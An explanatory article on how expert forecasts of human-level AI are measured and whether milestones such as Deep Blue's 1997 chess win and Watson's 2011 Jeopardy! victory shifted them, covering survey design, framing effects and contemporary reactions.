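# Whether AI milestones such as Deep Blue and Watson change expert opinion on timelines

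## How a change in expert opinion on AI timelines is measured

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. People often say that such events changed experts' minds about how soon machines will match people at everything else. Checking this requires records of what experts forecast before and after each event. Such records are scarce, and hardly anyone collected them for this purpose.

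A *milestone* is a publicly visible AI achievement with a clear criterion of success, such as beating a world champion. ChatGPT fits only loosely, since there was no agreed test for it to pass. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Careful forecasters give probabilities for several years. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts a 25% chance on AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His *50% year*, the year by which he thinks the ability is as likely as not to exist, is 2034. Most comparisons over time use only the 50% year. An *update* is a change in a forecaster's probabilities in response to evidence.

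A survey question also needs a defined level of ability. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, uses two definitions. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) as existing once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* has arrived when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not it is adopted, and both exclude jobs like jury service where being human is essential. Researchers' forecasts for the two lie decades apart, even though the definitions sound nearly the same.

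### Statements, cross-sections and panels

The most plentiful evidence is what individuals say after an event. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, reported on the speed of AI research at the AI company Anthropic, and within weeks Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted a series of frightened reactions from well-known forecasters. Such statements are useful because a named person often says what changed their view, but they are weak evidence about experts in general. The magazine openly chose "some of the most alarmed and influential voices", and researchers whose views the report didn't change have little reason to say so. By 2018, AI Impacts also knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, of varying quality, so a writer who wants to show a shift in either direction can probably find predictions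 to support it.

Knowing when someone says they changed their mind also doesn't establish why they did. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the people who revised their views after METR's report were catching up on evidence they should have absorbed months earlier. If he is right, the report triggered those updates but wasn't the main reason for them. He also points out that people mean different things by "timelines", which makes it risky to combine their statements.

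A *repeated cross-section* addresses the problem of who gets quoted by putting the same question at different times to different people from the same population. The AI Impacts surveys work this way. Katja Grace, who leads them, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team writes to every author it can reach from leading AI conferences and journals, keeps the invitation vague about the topic, pays participants, and repeats almost identical questions each time. In 2023 the team wrote to around 20,000 researchers, and 15% responded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such samples may still contain too many optimists about the field. This matters less for measuring changes in opinion, because a bias that stays the same from one survey to the next affects the level of the forecasts but leaves the change between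 them mostly intact.

Cross-sectional surveys can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because the people in the field may have changed instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that the median respondent to the 2023 survey had worked in their area for five years, so about half had not yet entered it when the 2016 survey went out. Some groups also forecast differently, with respondents who took their first degree in Asia expecting HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If their share of the sample rose by ten percentage points between two surveys, the 50% year would come forward by roughly one year even if nobody updated their forecast. This estimate is crude, since these dates don't average neatly, but it suggests that this particular difference could account for a small shift and not a large one. Grace and her colleagues also widened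 their invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, and found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

In a *panel*, researchers ask the same people the same question at different times, so they can see directly how each person's answer changes. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) describe what they believe was the first panel of AI forecasts. In 2019 they recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Only 84 replied, and the team could match the answers of 49 to their earlier ones. With so few people, a 14-year shift in the group's 50% year was not statistically significant. Dropout also may not have been random, since 14% of those who replied had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not reply.

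Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a larger panel of 264 experts and superforecasters (people selected for an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments). They estimated in the summer of 2025, and again about nine months later, how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale that places credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Individually, 74% of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. Surveys of different people at each date would have shown the small rise in the averages but missed this movement in both directions. The question concerned the size of AI's impact rather than its date of arrival, so the results are only limited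 evidence about timelines.

### What it would take to isolate one event

To attribute a shift in expert opinion to AlphaGo's victory, for example, a researcher would want to ask the same people the same question shortly before and after the match, with no other large event in between. Each condition rules out another explanation for the shift, but researchers have seldom met more than one or two of them at once.

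Changes in question wording make surveys harder to compare. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed a fresh sample in 2019, they defined their target as machines that can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2016 definition covered every task and also required lower cost. The new target is easier to reach, so the wording may explain part of any difference between the two samples. For the 49 people in the panel, they kept the old wording. They also changed the questions on narrower milestones, asking when a system would achieve them publicly, where the 2016 survey had asked when they would be feasible. This change would tend to make forecasts later, because a task can be feasible for years before anyone does it.

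The timing of the surveys also makes it hard to attribute a change in opinion to any one event. The panel's first answers date from May and June 2016, after AlphaGo had won its match, so the panel has no forecasts from before the event. The second set came more than three years later, enough time for many other things to influence machine-learning researchers. The 2023 AI Impacts survey came only a year after the one before it, but Grace and colleagues list many events from that year: the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, two widely publicised open letters about AI safety, and the first moves toward regulation in several countries. A shift over that year is good evidence that something changed expert opinion, but it can't show how much each event contributed.

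An event can also happen while a survey is open. The Forecasting Research Institute collected its second set of answers between April 20 and May 11, 2026. On May 8, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart of how long a task AI systems can complete. The model completed tasks of just over three hours at an 80% success rate, about what the panel's median members expected by the end of the year. Only people who answered in the last three days could have known this. In principle, comparing their answers with earlier ones would come closer to isolating the effect of a single event than anything described so far. The comparison would still need enough late answers and some assurance that people who answer late didn't already have different timelines.

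### How the wording moves the answer

A survey can ask for a timeline by giving respondents probabilities and asking for years, such as how many years until HLMI exists with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. It can also give the years and ask how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, so a consistent forecaster should give compatible answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, describes the two questions as logically equivalent but reports that respondents did not treat them as equivalent. A change in the answer caused by the wording of the question, without new information, is called a *framing effect*.

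In the 2019 survey, asking for years at fixed probabilities gave timelines about 43% shorter than asking for probabilities at fixed years. Zhang and colleagues report them as 57% shorter, but their regression used the logarithm of the waiting time and gave a coefficient of −0.570. Since e^−0.570 is about 0.57, the timelines were 57% as long. The team also asks anyone who cites the result to add that it would not remain statistically significant after a Holm correction, a standard adjustment for testing many variables at once.

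The 2019 estimate is somewhat fragile on its own, but the framing effect itself is not, since it also appeared in the AI Impacts surveys. Adamczewski (2024) tabulates the raw answers from the 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Researchers asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely gave a median of 20. Those asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years gave a median of 30%, and their median answer reached 50% only at 40 years. Nobody knows which framing produces better forecasts. AI Impacts uses both and weights them equally, which keeps its own surveys comparable. Comparing a poll from before a milestone with a poll from after it can mislead if the two use different framings, because the change of wording alone could halve or double the estimated wait.

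Whether the question asks about tasks or occupations matters even more. In 2023 the 50% year was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor, a gap of 69 years even though the two questions arguably describe the same event. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Respondents to the labor question first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have led them to give later dates. Readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Of seven articles that Adamczewski found quoting either result, six gave only the one for HLMI.

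A group's 50% year also depends on how researchers combine the individual answers. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities, averages the curves, and finds the year at which the average reaches 50%. Other reasonable methods give different years. For the 2016 answers, this method gives 2061, while Zhang and colleagues, who took medians of the curves' parameters, got 2058. Changes in code and data cleaning moved the 2022 result from 2059 to 2060. A shift of two or three years between surveys by different teams is therefore not evidence that opinion has changed.

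### The receding date

Suppose none of these problems occurs, and a forecaster answers the same question in 2016 and again in 2024. She thinks that as long as HLMI has not arrived, its chance of arriving in the next twelve months is always the same. Her median wait is 45 years, so the yearly chance *p* must satisfy (1 − *p*)^45 = 1/2, which gives about 1.5%.

In 2016 she gives 2061 as her 50% year. By 2024 HLMI has not arrived. Her yearly chance is still 1.5%, so her median wait is still 45 years, and her 50% year is now 2069. The date has moved back eight years although she has learned nothing about AI that would change her view of it. The change could still be reported as growing scepticism. In 2016 she had put about 12% on arrival by 2024. That possibility is now ruled out, and half of the remaining probability lies beyond 2069.

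A colleague of hers thinks HLMI will come when computers reach a certain power, which he expects around 2061. If computers stay on that schedule, he says 2061 both times and his distance shrinks from 45 years to 37, though he hasn't learned anything either. So when there is no news, his date stays the same, while for her it is the distance that does. A third forecaster, unsure what the yearly chance of HLMI is, would take eight years without it as a sign that the chance is low, so her date would move later and her distance would grow.

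Survey respondents may behave like the first forecaster without holding any theory. Adamczewski lists median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates of HLMI. Someone who answers "20 years" in two successive surveys has pushed the predicted date back by the time between them, quite possibly without noticing.

Both the date and the distance are therefore needed to tell whether opinion moved, but reports often give just one. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* led with a distance, 37 years to an even chance of HLMI. Grace and colleagues later described the same result as a date that had moved only one year since 2016. By the schedule-keeper's standard, opinion had barely changed in those six years. By the standard of a constant yearly chance, researchers who had learned nothing would have said 2067 in 2022, so their actual answer of 2060 was a fair-sized move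 toward earlier arrival. The change is clearer over the full run of surveys. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the fourth survey, gives a 50% year of 2061 in 2016 and 2042 at the end of 2024, so the distance fell from 45 years to 18. None of the three forecasters above could have given both answers without changing their mind.

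## Deep Blue and chess, 1997

No series of surveys like AI Impacts' covers Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. The evidence is mostly older forecasts about chess and what researchers and philosophers published around his two matches against the machine. It shows fairly well what they thought about chess, but reveals much less about their AI timelines.

### Why chess, and what people forecast

Early computer scientists chose chess partly for convenience, since it has few rules and an unambiguous result. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, conceded in 1949 that a chess program would have no practical importance. He hoped it would help researchers attack more significant problems, as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine* (2007).

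Many people also thought that playing chess well took general intelligence. Monty Newborn, who organised computer chess tournaments for decades, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013) that chess was the game "where one thought man's intellect was put to the real test". Kasparov went further in 1989, saying that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to read the best books and write the best plays, which he considered impossible. If chess is merely a convenient problem, a champion program shows only that computers can play chess well, but on Kasparov's view it would mean that human-level AI had more or less arrived.

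The best-known forecast came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, in a 1957 talk published the following year. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), which reprints the passage, they based the forecast on the speed of progress in the field. At the time, one computer played a fair game of checkers and several others knew the rudiments of chess. Simon's optimism extended beyond chess. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes him as saying in 1957 that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create".

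The forecast came true thirty years late, which didn't trouble Simon. When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for the reference in 1998, Simon supplied it and added that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again in the same position (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998).

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy in a game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy, the Stanford professor who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that none would, and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took on half of McCarthy's side of the bet, according to Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982). Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7 in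 Toronto, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

By then programs had improved enough to change Levy's expectations. In 1973 he had thought he would win the bet even if it were extended by ten years. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reproduces a later interview in which he said that ten years earlier he would have called the idea of a computer world champion "nonsense", but that he was now sure there would be one.

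Other experts took longer. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. Scientific American (1990) reported that when a journalist asked Kasparov in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. After more wins over grandmasters in 1989, a victory over the world champion began to look feasible. Much of the change in opinion about chess came before Deep Blue existed, as people watched programs improve each year.

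In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, and that the programs that could would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people. Such a program might say it was bored with chess and would rather discuss poetry. Davis quotes the passage in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls that he found it far-fetched even then. Hofstadter gave no date, but his forecast connects chess to timelines more directly than Simon's or Levy's, because it rules out beating everyone at chess without general intelligence.

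### How Deep Blue played

A chess program chooses its move by looking ahead. Its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on form a branching tree of positions. The tree is far too large to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an *evaluation function*, a formula that estimates how good a position is from features such as the pieces left on the board. It then works backwards using a rule called *minimax*, which assumes that the opponent picks the move worst for the program and the program picks the move best for itself. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, observed that minimax had worked in many game-playing programs although nobody had formally justified applying it to estimated scores.

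Deep Blue used 480 custom chess chips spread over 30 processors, and Hoekenga gives its average speed as 200 million moves a second. At that speed it could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, the average time allowed for a move. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so searching every line seven *plies* deep (a ply is one move by one player) would mean examining about 35^7, or 64 billion, positions, more than Deep Blue could cover in three minutes.

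Programs search deeper by skipping lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose a program has already found a move that leaves it level and is examining another. If it finds one reply that would make it lose a rook, it can drop the second move without looking at the remaining replies. *Alpha-beta* search works this way, and it selects the same move as a full search while examining a fraction of the positions. In their commentary in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata estimated that such procedures left Deep Blue perhaps four or five branches to follow at each ply instead of 35. With that reduction, a program can search roughly twice as deep with the same number of positions.

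The rest was chess knowledge, which people had put in by hand. The IBM team worked with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, gave the machine a large library of opening sequences, and refined its evaluation function so that the value of a feature depended on the kind of position. A bishop, for example, might count for more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. Simon and Munakata thought that this knowledge explained most of the improvement between the two matches. The machine's speed had only doubled, which adds about half a ply of depth when there are four or five branches per ply. Yet Kasparov and the grandmasters who watched all remarked on how differently it played.

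Kasparov won the first match, in Philadelphia in February 1996, by 4–2 after losing the first game. Deep Blue won the rematch, in New York from May 3 to 11, 1997, by 3½–2½, according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. Kasparov won the first game of the rematch. In the second, he offered a pawn as bait, which computers usually took. Deep Blue ignored it and continued its attack. Kasparov resigned, but people following on the internet soon showed that he could have drawn. The next three games were draws. In the last game, Kasparov played an opening move out of order and resigned after Deep Blue's 19th move.

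If Kasparov had held the draw in the second game and everything else had gone the same way, the match would have ended 3–3. The result therefore depended partly on his nerves, and a forecaster had little reason to treat it much differently from a tie. In the other commentary, the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan admits that he was stunned, because he had expected Kasparov to win easily. He also thought that the human's defeat was inevitable, whether in 1997 or in 2007.

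How Deep Blue won largely determined what its win could show. Simon and Newell had expected a program to become champion, but Simon told The New York Times in *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* that he hadn't understood it would do so by brute force. He had expected it to be selective, considering only the promising moves as a grandmaster does. Hofstadter had assumed that no narrow method would be enough. Neither Simon nor Hofstadter foresaw that a machine could beat the champion using custom chips and chess knowledge that were of no use for reading a book.

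### What researchers wrote around the matches

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, left an unusually clear record of changing his mind about computer chess. After the 1996 match, he told students in his introductory course that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. Within fifteen months he admitted that he was wrong, in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), published days after the rematch. But he also wrote that AI had "no big breakthroughs on the horizon" and advanced through many small improvements, of which computer chess was an example. Nothing in the article suggests that he expected human-level AI any sooner.

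McCarthy had been willing to bet on a date for chess but was much more cautious about AI as a whole. In the early 1970s he held that nobody could estimate when human-level AI would come, because it almost certainly required conceptual breakthroughs. His *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review published in *Science* a month after the match, gives no date either. He called the victory a major sporting event and the culmination of a long engineering effort. He also thought that needing many millions of times as much computing as a human player to reach this level showed how little researchers understood about intelligence. That ratio is about right by Simon and Munakata's figures, since they doubted that people ever consider more than 1,000 branches before a move.

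McCarthy complained about what researchers had given up to win at chess. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use because it is easy to study. McCarthy replied that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Early programs had discarded unpromising moves before examining them, and one Soviet program had rejected moves by analogy with similar ones that had already failed. Both techniques disappeared because programs did better in tournaments by calculating more.

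McCarthy also pointed out that people divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse them partly separately. He argued that on a board four times as wide, humans would play almost as well as before, while programs would be unable to search deeply. He thought the ability to divide a position was essential for Go, and wrote that nobody yet knew how to give it to computers effectively. As a remedy, he proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical machines. He still valued chess as a research tool, and the match apparently confirmed his view that the hard part of AI remained undone.

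Simon and McCarthy disagreed about how much credit Deep Blue's knowledge deserved. Simon had some stake in this, having argued for decades that thinking consists largely of recognition and selective search. But the disagreement makes little difference to timelines, because hand-coded chess knowledge carries over to other tasks no better than chess chips do. Simon was happy to say that Deep Blue was thinking, but he and Munakata placed grandmaster chess only near the top of the middle level on a three-level scale of difficulty. They wrote that computers remained far behind people in complex everyday environments, and that programs would need to learn patterns themselves rather than have people program them in.

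Hofstadter changed his mind about chess before Deep Blue won the 1997 match. In February 1996, after Kasparov won their first match, Hofstadter told The New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He credited the progress of computers over the previous decade, so the one game Deep Blue had won was only part of the reason. He called that win a watershed but said it had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent, and he compared playing chess without deep thought to flying without flapping one's wings. He thought music and literature were different because they required a soul. He didn't rule out that a machine might one day learn from experience and feel things, but he gave no date. Years later, in an interview excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he still asked "so what?" about Deep Blue because it had revealed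 nothing about how people play. His view of AI itself changed in 2023, with chatbots.

In the same newspaper article, the philosopher John Searle dismissed the idea that Deep Blue was thinking. He said chess is mathematically trivial because both players have perfect information and every position has an optimal move. A machine that plays it better than people was therefore, in his view, no more important than a calculator that adds better. He also held that human intelligence requires consciousness, and asked whether the computer worried about its next move. Searle had argued for years against the idea that machines could think, and a different result in 1997 would have given him no reason to reconsider, because his objection concerned what goes on inside a machine rather than how well it performs.

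In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997), the philosopher Tim van Gelder rejected both alarm about the arrival of superhuman machines and the claim that Deep Blue was a glorified cash register. He credited it with real intelligence of a formal kind, suited to problems with exact rules where nothing outside the problem matters. He considered common sense, which people use to hold a conversation or do the shopping, a separate ability that machines had hardly begun to acquire. He expected AI researchers to succeed eventually, but thought common sense "may well take centuries".

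Van Gelder used chess as evidence for a long timeline. Chess had taken decades longer than early forecasters promised, and it had turned out to be the easy problem. Alan Turing's 1950 prediction that machines would converse convincingly by the end of the century was also failing. Van Gelder doesn't say in the essay what he believed before the match, so it can't establish that he changed his view. Still, his argument shows that a reasonable person could take an AI success as a reason to expect human-level AI to take longer.

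### The AI effect

The *AI effect* is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Many reactions to Deep Blue showed it. Johnson, in *Man Still Most Interesting Computer*, written for The New York Times the week after the match, observed that people who felt diminished by the result found it easy to explain away. In 1996, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo had asked "what's the new arbitrary measure?", and suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* reports AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord's view that the true test was the ability to create, for instance by writing fiction. Papers at *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov*, a 1997 workshop held by the AAAI, the main American AI society, included "Deep Blue is Still an Infant" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough". Van Gelder noted that IBM, too,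 was quick to advertise its machine's limitations, and suspected that the company didn't want the public to think of it as Dr Frankenstein.

Critics regard this habit as evasion, because if people abandon every test once a machine passes it, no achievement can count in favour of AI and their scepticism no longer depends on evidence. McDermott supported this side, although he agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent. Many commentators had said that it showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly" through millions of moves. He replied that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that what neurons do is presumably not intelligent either.

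He asked readers to suppose that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions studied in the past. People call this insight because the player isn't aware of making the comparisons and the right position simply comes to mind. If a computer made the same comparisons, people would call the process blind because they could see how laborious it was. By that standard, understanding how a machine works would be enough to rule out calling it insightful.

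This is a good argument against the charge of blindness, but it doesn't address McDermott's own reason for not calling Deep Blue "intelligent", which was that it could do only one thing. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. Davis, writing after the 1996 match, pointed out that it couldn't answer basic questions, such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one.

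Defenders of the sceptics can build on this to argue that people were right to drop chess as a test of general intelligence once it turned out to measure something else. Chess had been treated as such a test because people assumed that only general intelligence could produce championship play. Anyone who held that assumption in May 1997 had to conclude either that Deep Blue was generally intelligent or that the assumption was false. Enough was known about the machine's design to show that the assumption was false, and the machine could do nothing on Kasparov's list from 1989.

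Sceptics' reply predates 1997. Michie wrote in 1973 that robotics looks simple but is the most complex of the problems AI researchers had attempted. He argued that amateurs can see that grandmaster chess is deep, but that in moving around and handling objects "every man is a Grandmaster", and long practice keeps people from noticing how difficult these tasks are.

The sceptics, then, had the stronger argument about chess, but some of them learned less from it than they should have. Hofstadter had been wrong about which abilities require general intelligence, which should have made him less confident about the next candidates, but in 1996 he claimed with much the same assurance that music and literature require it. Davis said Kasparov won that year because his power of abstraction let him find the machine's weaknesses, and added that the essential point would stand even if the next program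 overcame that power. Since Davis's point was meant to hold whichever side won, Kasparov's win was not evidence for it.

The AI effect also helps explain why the commentary contains so few dates. Someone who decides that chess needs less intelligence than they thought can fully accept Deep Blue's achievement without changing their timeline.

### The missing survey

Only a survey could show whether researchers who published nothing changed their timelines, and the most recent one before the match was 25 years old. That 1972 poll, reported in Michie's 1973 article, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence how many years it would take for a computing system to show intelligence at adult human level. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the answers were roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The median was 50 years,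 or 2022.

These forecasts were much more cautious than Simon's. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost three quarters of them had not been proved wrong 43 years later, despite early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. The poll also covered the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Michie treated the results as samples of subjective opinion because he saw no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress.

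AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* lists no other survey until 2005, eight years after Deep Blue's win. The 26 technology experts surveyed that year gave a median of 2085 for AI that could functionally replicate a human brain. AI Impacts reports an informal poll at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, in which 41% of participants said it would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Individual predictions are also scarce for much of the period before the match. A reader commenting on *AI timeline predictions are we getting better* noticed that a plot of published forecasts has a gap from about 1978 to 1994.

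The median respondent expected human-level AI in 50 years in the 1972 poll and in 80 years in the 2005 poll, which gives no hint that Deep Blue shortened timelines. But the polls asked different people about differently defined abilities, and the later one had only 26 respondents. Long stretches of disappointment with AI between the polls could also have pushed forecasts back. If researchers shortened their timelines in the summer of 1997 and lengthened them again over the next few years, neither poll would have recorded it.

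## Watson and the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011

Unlike Deep Blue's win, Watson's victory came shortly after some surveys of AI timelines and shortly before others. IBM wanted another event like Deep Blue's win. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), a set of slides by the project's leader, listed "The Next Deep Blue" among the project's aims, along with scientific advances and usefulness to IBM's customers.

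*Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show with clues on almost any subject, often built on puns or allusions. Watson's opponents were Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, who had won more money on the show than anyone else. The three played two games, broadcast over three evenings from February 14 to 16, 2011. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. Ferrucci (2013) recalls watching Watson win at IBM's research laboratory on January 14, so the result had been secret for a month.

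### How Watson answered a clue

Watson had no internet connection. It worked from a large store of text that included encyclopedias, dictionaries and news articles. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) calls the system's design DeepQA. A clue from the end of the first game shows the steps. The category was "U.S. Cities", and contestants had to name the city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle.

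Watson first parsed the clue to work out what type of answer was needed and how the parts of the sentence were related. It then ran many searches of its text and collected possible answers, often more than a hundred. For each candidate, it looked for further evidence, for instance by putting it into the clue and searching for passages that resembled the completed sentence. Dozens of separate programs scored this evidence. One might check whether the candidate was the right type of thing, another whether the dates fitted, and another how closely the wording matched.

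A statistical model then combined the scores into a confidence, which estimated the probability that the candidate was right. IBM had trained the model on thousands of old clues with known answers to learn how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Watson pressed its buzzer if the confidence of the best candidate passed a threshold, which varied with the state of the game.

Many viewers found it hilarious when Watson answered "Toronto" to the last clue of a game. The right answer was Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway. Watson's confidence was very low, and it had bet only $947. It would not have answered an ordinary clue with so little confidence, but everyone has to answer the last one. Watson did not use the category heading to rule out a Canadian city, because headings on the show are often jokes and it had learned not to rely on them.

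In principle, very little of this design was specific to quiz shows. A program that finds and weighs evidence in text might work on other texts, while Deep Blue's chips were useless for anything but chess. So there was a better case for treating Watson as news about AI in general than there had been for Deep Blue.

### The buzzer

Contestants on *Jeopardy!* may not buzz until the host has finished reading the clue and a staff member has switched on the buzzers. Pressing too early locks a player out for a quarter of a second. A light signaled to Jennings and Rutter when they could press. Watson received an electronic signal, and an electromagnet pushed its button within about a hundredth of a second, much faster than a person can react to a light. Jennings complained in *Slate* that the fastest thumb usually wins even when all the players are human.

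Ferrucci argued in defence that people can time their press to the end of the host's sentence, which Watson could not do because it could not hear him. Jennings and Rutter did sometimes buzz first this way, but they had to guess the moment correctly each time, while Watson did not have to guess. Others defended the rules by arguing that buzzer skill is part of the game. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, replied that the organisers had already made allowances for the machine by sending it the clues as text. He suggested delaying its buzzer by a tenth of a second.

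The critics were right that the final scores are a poor measure of how much better Watson was at answering questions, or whether it was better at all. When three players know the answer to the same clue, the quickest takes the money, so a small advantage in speed can produce a huge margin. But few people had expected a program to answer such clues within seconds and judge so well when it was likely to be wrong. This would have been just as impressive if Watson had buzzed more slowly and the match had been closer, as Aaronson agreed.

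### Understanding and dates

Jennings had been a software engineer, and he changed his mind about what computers could do. SF Magazine quotes him saying he had taken some AI classes and "knew there were no computers" able to do what winning on the show requires. In *Slate* he described himself and Rutter as the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to a new generation of thinking machines. His training was relevant, but his change of mind concerned quiz shows and perhaps office work, and he gave no dates.

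In "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", an article in *The Wall Street Journal*, John Searle repeated his best-known argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for answering Chinese questions. His answers might convince people outside that he understands Chinese, although he only matches symbols. Searle thought Watson was in the same position. As with Deep Blue, his objection had no bearing on AI timelines.

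The inventor Ray Kurzweil had long predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the *Turing test*, in which judges hold typed conversations with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart. Watson pleased him, and he kept to 2029. Someone who already thought progress was on schedule would be expected to react this way, so his enthusiasm isn't evidence that Watson changed his view.

Unusually, Aaronson gave timeline estimates for both before and after Watson. On February 17, a reader asked whether Watson had softened his pessimism about human-like AI. He replied that it had cut his best guess for the time until the *singularity*, a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence, from about 5,000 years to about 4,000. He added that he had made up both figures, which he said was the standard method in the field.

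Aaronson was joking, but he also made a serious argument about timelines. He wondered whether anyone could have built Watson in 2000. A reader pointed out that Watson's hardware could perform 80 trillion calculations a second, while the fastest supercomputer in November 2000 managed 4.9 trillion. Aaronson thought that if hardware had been the obstacle, this was great news for AI, because it would suggest that language had been hard for computers because they were too slow, rather than because researchers lacked some fundamental insight into the brain. Computing power grows fairly predictably, so anyone who accepted this had some basis for a forecast, unlike McCarthy, who thought human-level AI needed conceptual breakthroughs. Another reader doubted that Watson needed so much computing, and gave more credit to Wikipedia.

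Aaronson also asked how many more steps as large as the one from chess to *Jeopardy!* it would take to reach the Turing test, and wondered whether it was 100 or 1,000. A reader guessed two or three. The step from chess had taken 14 years. At that pace, the reader's two or three steps would take until 2039 or 2053, and Aaronson's lower figure of 100 would take 1,400 years. They agreed about what Watson had done, but the match offered almost no evidence about how many steps were left.

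### The surveys of 2009 to 2013

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference on *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Respondents estimated when AI would pass a Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science, and surpass people altogether. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave AI a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. When some asked which version of the test was meant, the organisers told them to imagine an hour's conversation, since a chatbot might pass a five-minute one by trickery.

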